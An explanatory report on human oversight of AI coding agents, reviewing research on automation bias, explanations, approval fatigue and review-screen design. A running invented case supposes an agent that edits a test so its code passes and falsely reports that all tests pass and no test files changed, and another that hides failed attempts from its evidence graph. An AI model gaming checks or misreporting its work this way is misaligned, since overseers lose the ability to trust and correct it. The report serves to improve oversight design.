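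Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and they tended to trust those answers less. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. The experiment counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over it to see its web address. It did not record whether anyone opened a source, so it can't show how reading one affects trust.

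Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none, but the direct comparison they describe covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 and answers without citations averaged 7.73, which was not a statistically significant difference. One of their main tests treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

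The experiment measured trust but did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. More trust would be appropriate if the sources supported the answers, but most participants couldn't know whether they did, because they seldom looked even at the addresses. A reviewer at work has more at stake and may check more often. If she doesn't, a citation to line 1,482 could make the judge's verdict more persuasive without making it more reliable. The display can reduce this risk by marking the citation "line found, quotation matches, support not checked".

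### Linking each claim to its evidence

A single citation can't show how the parts of a finding depend on one another. Qian and Ge propose a verification graph, a map of an AI-generated report that links each claim to its evidence and to the claims it depends on. They write it as A = (C, E, L, D, P, M), with these parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the coding case |
|---|---|---|
| C: claims | Small statements that someone can check separately | The ticket asked for new behaviour; the old test contradicts it; the edit was legitimate |
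| E: evidence | Sources, test results or log lines, each with its location | The ticket, line 1,482 and the file comparison |
| L: links | Whether evidence supports, contradicts, supersedes or gives context to a claim | The ticket supports the claim about new behaviour |
| D: dependencies | Which claims rest on others | Legitimacy rests on the other two claims |
| P: provenance | Tool calls, settings and other records of the process | The agent's commands and their times |
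| M: costs | The effort that checking requires | Seconds to open the ticket, minutes to rerun the tests |

Qian and Ge keep separate budgets for representation, checking and trust. The representation budget covers the effort of building and maintaining the graph. The checking budget covers the time or computing power that the checks use. The trust budget covers the effort of finding out whether the checks are reliable, for example by testing the judge on edits that people have already assessed. The budgets are separate because minutes of a reviewer's time and minutes of computing don't add up to a meaningful total. The aim is to choose the checks most likely to expose a serious flaw, or to clear sound work, within those budgets.

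In the paper's illustrative example, an agent reports that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, 5.8 points above an older method's 52.3. Both scores are correct, but the comparison is invalid because the new method ran on a set of questions called "test" and the older one on an outdated set called "test_v1". A reviewer who reads only the prose might use 40 minutes of computing time to reproduce the 58.1 and still miss the problem. The graph links the claimed gain to both scores, and each score to the settings that produced it, so code can compare the settings in about three seconds.

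The figures are invented, and Qian and Ge propose a research programme rather than report tests of a working system. Their example suits the method because both settings were in the logs and a simple comparison exposed the flaw. Whether a ticket covers a particular test is harder to reduce to a comparison.

Qian and Ge stress that the graph doesn't prove that a claim is true. A model that breaks prose into claims may drop an important condition, and a link marked "supports" may be wrong. Each check also depends on a specification of what counts as evidence and how much risk is acceptable, so two auditors can reach different verdicts on the same graph. For questions of value, the graph can show who decided and whether they followed the procedure, but not that the decision was right.

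The system under review may also produce much of the graph. An agent could add many well-formed links to favourable evidence and leave out its four failed attempts at the original test. Every link might then be accurate, and the reviewer would see no contradiction. The company can make this harder by building the evidence list from attested fields, so that every test run appears whether or not the agent mentions it. The reviewer would then see the four failures beside line 1,482, though she would still have to decide what they mean.

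## How do human reviewers respond to machine advice?

In the invented coding case, the judge's verdict can lead the reviewer into two kinds of mistake. Suppose the agent removed a condition from the old test because its own code could not meet it. The reviewer could see this by comparing the two versions of the file, but she accepts the judge's verdict that the edit was legitimate. Following wrong advice in this way is an error of commission. If the agent also deleted a safety warning, and the reviewer misses the deletion because the judge did not flag it, she makes an error of omission.

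### Errors of commission and omission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the participants using it often missed the event, and they did worse at monitoring than those without an aid. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other indicators that were always accurate.

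Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute these errors to how people divide their attention. A person with several things to do pays less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling, and so overlooks problems it fails to detect. Errors of commission can arise in the same way, because the person may not check other evidence or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

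People can also miss problems when an aid declines to give an opinion. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that letting an AI abstain reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased the number of missed cases. A reviewer might likewise take "unresolved" to mean "probably fine".

### Checking a model's answers

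Most recent experiments study errors of commission, in which people accept wrong advice, because these are easy to test by showing people a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two such experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The model was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

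In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and gave a probability. They then questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat and could revise their answer. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat, and half knew they could earn a £6 bonus for effective questioning.

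The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. They recorded a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI output.

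| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No help (everyone's first answer) | 55% |
| Chat with the model | 69% |
| Arguments for both options, then chat | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The model's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with the model's list of points to check | 73% |
| Online research only (ten people) | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

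In the first experiment, the chat helped people a great deal, but their overall accuracy of 71% was still significantly below the model's. They would have done better by copying its answers. Each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly, and they got 72 of those 192 questions right. The overall score implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 right answers. The effect of a review on accuracy is:

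change in accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those caught) − (share that are right × share of those rejected)

Here that is 0.25 × 0.375 − 0.75 × 0.18, or a loss of about four percentage points. The formula counts every mistake equally, so a company that considers a missed violation much worse than a false alarm might still want this review. If the reviewers' habits stayed the same, a more accurate model would make the loss larger, since there would be fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject.

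Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right option during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Such questioning would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer. It did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, though an exploratory analysis found that it improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. The bonus had no significant effect.

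In the second experiment, the list of points to check did not help, perhaps because experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to steer a non-expert well. More worryingly, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Someone who finds that one of the model's claims is true may trust its conclusion too much. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate this effect, because no randomly assigned group researched the questions without seeing the model's answer. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which the most accessible sources mislead people. The ten people who worked without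 AI are too few to settle this. Two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants, and two scored at or close to 50%.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people with a model's help outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that many participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The reviewer in the coding case may have that advantage if she knows what the company meant by its ticket.

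### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reports a more complicated result.

Participants read greenhouse gas emissions from tables in ten company reports. Each screen offered a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, although the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. They randomly varied three conditions:

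- whether anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the right one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus

The researchers then scored the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures. They called accepting a wrong figure undercorrection (an error of commission) and rejecting a correct one overcorrection.

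When participants had to enter the right figure, they rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% when they did not have to enter it. A regression that accounted for other factors found no difference in accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence that effort discourages correction, but not that it makes people's work less accurate. If an oversight system lets reviewers approve with one click but requires written reasons for rejection, they may raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

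Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. People with favourable attitudes towards AI accepted more wrong figures, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants and could not assign attitudes at random. The kind of mistake mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. Checking the edited test file is more like applying those rules than spotting a wrong digit.

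The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions themselves changed people's judgment.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

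*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a newer study with a more useful comparison, in which nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. The table shows the results for scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms right, correct suggestion | Mammograms right, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
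|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The drops in the mammogram columns overstate the harm of wrong advice, because they compare it with correct advice, which may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In the aneurysm study, the most experienced readers rated the same number of scans unremarkable with and without the false findings. With only 30 readings per condition, this is weak evidence that false findings don't influence experts.

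A third study found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, or 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where the experts could have made this error. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

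These experts may have changed their minds so seldom partly because they had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. The realism of the task may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four studies that found none had all used experts on tasks suited to their work. The mammogram experiment is a counterexample, so a reviewer's professional standing is not a reliable safeguard.

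### When people trust AI too little

People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Beck and colleagues did not see a similar effect after three wrong suggestions, so a few early errors don't always produce lasting distrust.

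Radiologists can undervalue AI predictions as well as defer to them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both respond to the same shadow on an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, a second model judge adds little if it reads the same stale log as the first. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either a person or the AI than to both.

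A reviewer can discount an AI's opinion and still work less hard because of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They underused the predictions mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The judge's 0.92 could therefore lead the reviewer to read less of the session record without making her final decision depend much more on the verdict.

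The label "AI" can itself change how experts respond. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too lenient.

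The outcome was the distance between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would score 3.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers deferred to AI on harsh marks, correcting them less when they believed an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 22% in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

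The teachers' attitudes did not predict this result. On average, teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students and doubted that it was ethical. The paper attributes more than half of the extra deference to the AI's perceived ability. That explanation is hard to accept because it also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both situations. If the pattern extends to oversight, reviewers might be slow to overturn a judge that condemns good work. Nobody has tested this, and grading a student differs in many ways from reviewing an agent's work.

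Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and their results help reconcile findings of over-reliance with findings of distrust. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This suggests that reviewers add the most when they have their own knowledge or evidence.

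### Repeated approval and loss of skill

The experiments above lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, but someone who supervises agents for a living may approve their actions for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this work weakens the abilities it requires. An agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this argument to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare failures in which they are most needed.

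Users' approvals could create a feedback loop. Developers may treat them as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which make careless approval even easier.

This position paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer". Its evidence for approval fatigue is an Anthropic engineering post, an online encyclopedia of coding patterns, a working paper and a study of people supervising unmanned vehicles. Its evidence for loss of skill includes an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study measured how well people oversee an agent. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper gives no example of a system where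 it has occurred.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about "oversight saturation", warning that reviewers may stop scrutinising requests long before any failure reveals that they have stopped. This, too, is an inference from earlier research on automation.

Fatigue can also lead reviewers to dismiss warnings. Ancker and colleagues (2017), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that clinicians became less likely to accept computerised reminders as they received more of them. A tired reviewer may therefore approve too many of an agent's requests, or ignore real alerts from a monitor whose alerts are mostly false. Counting approvals would not show whether the reviewer was tired or the agents had improved.

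One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate documents, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not whether people get better at it with practice.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

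The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person received two correct programs, two with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a defect that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the program met every requirement. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes before handing the work over.

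Participants resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

These were errors of omission, and the participants had been given a computed fact, the report that the checks had passed. The report was true, but it covered less than they needed to know. Most of them missed the defects even though they had been told about this limit in advance. The experiment shows that reviewers can fail even when all the information they get from the system is accurate. It doesn't show that the passing result caused the misses, because no group reviewed the same programs without the checks.

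The time people spent on a task predicted their success better than their confidence did. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of that difference must be the time needed for the repair. Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict success.

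Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents were no better at finding defects than those who seldom did, which is some evidence that people won't adapt through use alone. Participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, but practice with the tasks may have contributed to the improvement.

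A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The size of this difference is very uncertain because those 11 tasks came from six people and the two counts add up to one fewer success than the paper's overall total.

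Interviews suggest that professionals take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on the same interviews, some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Interviews can't measure how many errors these habits cause.

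In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams that assessed whether quantitative social science research was reproducible, a task that resembles an audit. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

The medical and question-answering experiments give good reason to expect that reviewers of agents will sometimes follow wrong advice, but they don't show how often. They also contained far more errors than most agent sessions do. The model was wrong on 25% of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, and two-thirds of the programs in the coding study had defects. A reviewer who sees one bad session in 200 has much less reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how many faults she would catch.

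None of these experiments gave reviewers an agent's session record, the results of fixed checks and a model judge's verdict, and varied whether the verdict was right. Such an experiment could measure how often people follow a wrong verdict that the computed facts contradict, and how often they miss a fault that neither the checks nor the judge reported. To measure approval fatigue, it would need to run for months, with known faults hidden among ordinary sessions at a realistic rate.

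## Which ways of presenting facts and advice improve review?

A designer can change when reviewers see a model's advice, what evidence comes with it, how the screen labels it and how often reviewers have to decide. The clearest benefit has come from giving people evidence they can check quickly. No published experiment appears to have tested visually separating computed facts from advice, so the support for it comes from studies of similar designs.

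### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a commit-first review, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think harder about advice: committing to an answer first, having to click a button to see the advice, and waiting 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

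| What people had | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice with an explanation, shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs | 57% | 27% |

The designs more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI were even more accurate on those meals. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so the designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages. These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they are only indirect evidence for commit-first review.

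Participants also found the designs more complex than immediate advice, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three similar designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Commit-first review, in which reviewers record an answer before seeing the advice, is still worth using in difficult cases because a company can compare the first and final answers to see what the advice changed. If reviewers often switch from right answers to wrong ones, the company can stop showing them the advice.

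### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation might help a reviewer spot bad advice, or it might only make the advice more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

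Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations like these fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. On harder mazes, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and simpler explanations helped more. Paying more for right answers also helped, although the bonuses in Beck and colleagues' and Recchia and colleagues' experiments did not. Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one.

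*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing facts with advice. In it, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three paragraphs that ordinary code had selected by matching words, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

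Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for the whole article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. Accepting a right answer raises accuracy and acceptance equally, so any gap between the two rates comes from the wrong answers:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.30 × (share of wrong answers caught − share missed)

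The last two columns of the table are estimates from this formula.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People shown explanations worked fastest but missed more than half of the errors, and they were just as confident as the others. The paragraphs had a drawback too, as people who saw them rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out information people needed.

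The experiment probably overstates the harm of explanations in general, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The participants were also members of the public rather than professional reviewers. Still, the results are a good reason to show the reviewer in the coding case the company's ticket and the changed lines of the test before showing any model's account of them.

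### Labels that show where a statement came from

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without a label, people could not tell fabricated texts (rated 6.28) from true ones (5.78). With a "Made with AI" banner, the ratings were 5.04 and 6.70. Ratings were most accurate with a panel that listed sources and showed how many claims had passed verification, such as "5/5", at 3.93 for fabricated texts and 8.08 for true ones.

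However, the panel was always right because the researchers had set it by hand. When they tested the automatic score that would set it in practice on 200 AI-generated answers, its AUROC was 0.535, close to chance. People in the experiment clearly responded to the panel, so a wrong "5/5" might well have misled them, but the researchers did not test one. The comparison is also less certain because the fabrications shown with the panel all concerned one topic, matcha tea.

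A label should therefore describe only what the system has established. "212 of 214 tests passed on a clean rerun" is safer than "verified", which a reviewer could take to cover the edited test. If the judge's verdict is labelled as advice, she knows where it came from, but she still needs evidence to decide whether it is right.

### Planted errors and fewer approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest planted-error test of agent oversight so far, which the company ran while changing its product. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

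The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

This is strong evidence that frequent permission requests are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. The published results omit how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

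Anthropic now lets the classifier decide on most actions by default and recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The model's verdict is then binding, and nobody sees the actions it wrongly allows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft also favours sending people only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how asking for fewer approvals could make a system safer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, after which her reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%. When the system sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did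 not test it on people.

Mitchell and colleagues propose grouping requests, so that an agent finishes a logical unit of work before a person reviews all of its changes together. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with larger decisions, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Grouping works only for actions that the company can still undo.

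Planted errors might also improve review, for example if reviewers who miss one get a break or more training. There is little evidence on this yet, and telling reviewers about their misses might make them more alert only for a short time.

### A review screen for the coding example

The screen below applies these findings to the invented case. It assumes the system has also restored the original test file and rerun the tests, and that 211 passed. Nobody has tested the screen as a whole.

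| Order | What the reviewer sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | "Approval blocked: 2 of 214 tests did not pass, and 1 test file changed" | She learns at once which rules she would be overriding |
| 2. Computed facts | The two tests by name, each marked "failed" or "did not run"; the old and new versions of the edited test; the result with the old test restored | She can check these quickly, and they don't depend on the judge |
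| 3. Agent's claims | "All 214 tests pass" and "No test files changed", each beside the result that contradicts it | The contradiction gives her a reason to look closely |
| 4. Gaps | Changed lines of the program that no test runs | A passing test may not cover the change |
| 5. Her first answer | "Does the ticket ask for the behaviour in the new test?" with the choices yes, no and can't tell | She considers the main question before the judge can influence her |
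| 6. Advice, hidden until she answers | "A model considers this edit legitimate", the line it cites, and "line found, quotation matches, support not checked" | The label doesn't suggest that code has confirmed the verdict |
| 7. Final decision | Approve, reject or ask for more evidence, with a short reason for each | Approving takes as much effort as rejecting |

The list of gaps addresses a problem that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. Participants made at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but they tested relevant risks and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. One program failed to subtract refunds from a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants had revealing evidence on the screen but missed its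 meaning.

A program can list the changed lines that no test runs. Deciding which of the ticket's requirements lack a test takes judgment, so a model's list of those requirements would belong with the advice.

The screen leaves out the judge's confidence of 0.92. If the company has measured the judge's error rate on similar edits, the screen could show that instead, for example "wrong on 16 of 200 earlier edits". The reviewer can change her answer after reading the advice, and the system keeps both answers.

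A review tool that hides the judge's advice must still show the reviewer any alarm the judge raises. If the judge detects that the agent deleted a safety warning, the tool shows this after the reviewer's first answer, and she has to respond to it before she can approve the change. Otherwise, hiding the advice to protect her from the judge's errors could make her miss a problem that only the judge found.

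Only the reviewer can lift the block, and she must name the rule she is overriding and give her reason. A company might also require a second person to approve an override when the change affects payments or customer data.

This review would take several minutes, so a company could not use it for every action an agent takes. It suits finished changes that a fixed check has blocked or a judge has flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, nobody would find the faults that both the checks and the judge missed.

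### Measuring whether review works

The company could test the screen with 80 old changes, 40 faulty and 40 sound. Engineers would first confirm which changes are faulty, and the system would block any planted change from reaching customers, even if a reviewer approved it. The changes would be split into two sets of 40, each with 20 faulty cases. Half of the reviewers would see the first set with the judge's advice and the second without it, and the other half would do the reverse.

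Suppose the judge flags 30 of the faulty cases and passes the other ten. With one reviewer in each half, the results might look like this:

| Invented results | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 30 faults the judge flags | 18 | 28 |
| Caught, of the 10 faults the judge passes | 6 | 2 |
| Caught, of all 40 faults | 24 | 30 |
| Wrongly rejected, of 40 sound cases | 6 | 5 |

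The advice seems helpful overall, since reviewers catch six more faults and reject one fewer sound change. But the judge alone would have caught the same number of faults, 30, as reviewers with advice. Of the ten faults the judge misses, reviewers with advice catch only two, down from six without it. This is a concern if the company employs reviewers mainly to find the judge's mistakes.

Forty faulty cases are enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. The rise from 24 to 30 is 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −5 to +35. A gap as large as the one between whole articles and explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment would probably be detectable. The company would need more cases and more reviewers to measure smaller effects.

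The override rate, the share of the judge's verdicts that reviewers overturn, would not have shown any of this. Suppose the judge is wrong on 14 of the 80 cases, and two reviewers each override it eight times, a rate of 10%. If the first reviewer overturns eight wrong verdicts and the second overturns eight correct ones, the first is left with six errors and the second with 22.

Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic takes its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many approve by reflex, but concedes that most requests are probably for safe commands. The planted commands are much better evidence, because every approval of one was a mistake.

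Reviewers who face 40 faults in 80 cases will expect faults, so the company should spread the cases through ordinary work. If ten of 2,000 ordinary sessions are bad, adding the 80 planted cases would still raise the share of bad work from 0.5% to about 2.4%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge individual performance. The company should tell reviewers that planted cases exist and use the results to assess the screen, not to rank reviewers.

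### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The article does not limit how often overseers may follow wrong advice.

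These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline of 2 August. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This category includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside it, but an agent that screens job applicants could be covered.

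Awareness is a weak remedy if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued more broadly that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift responsibility to overseers. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can.

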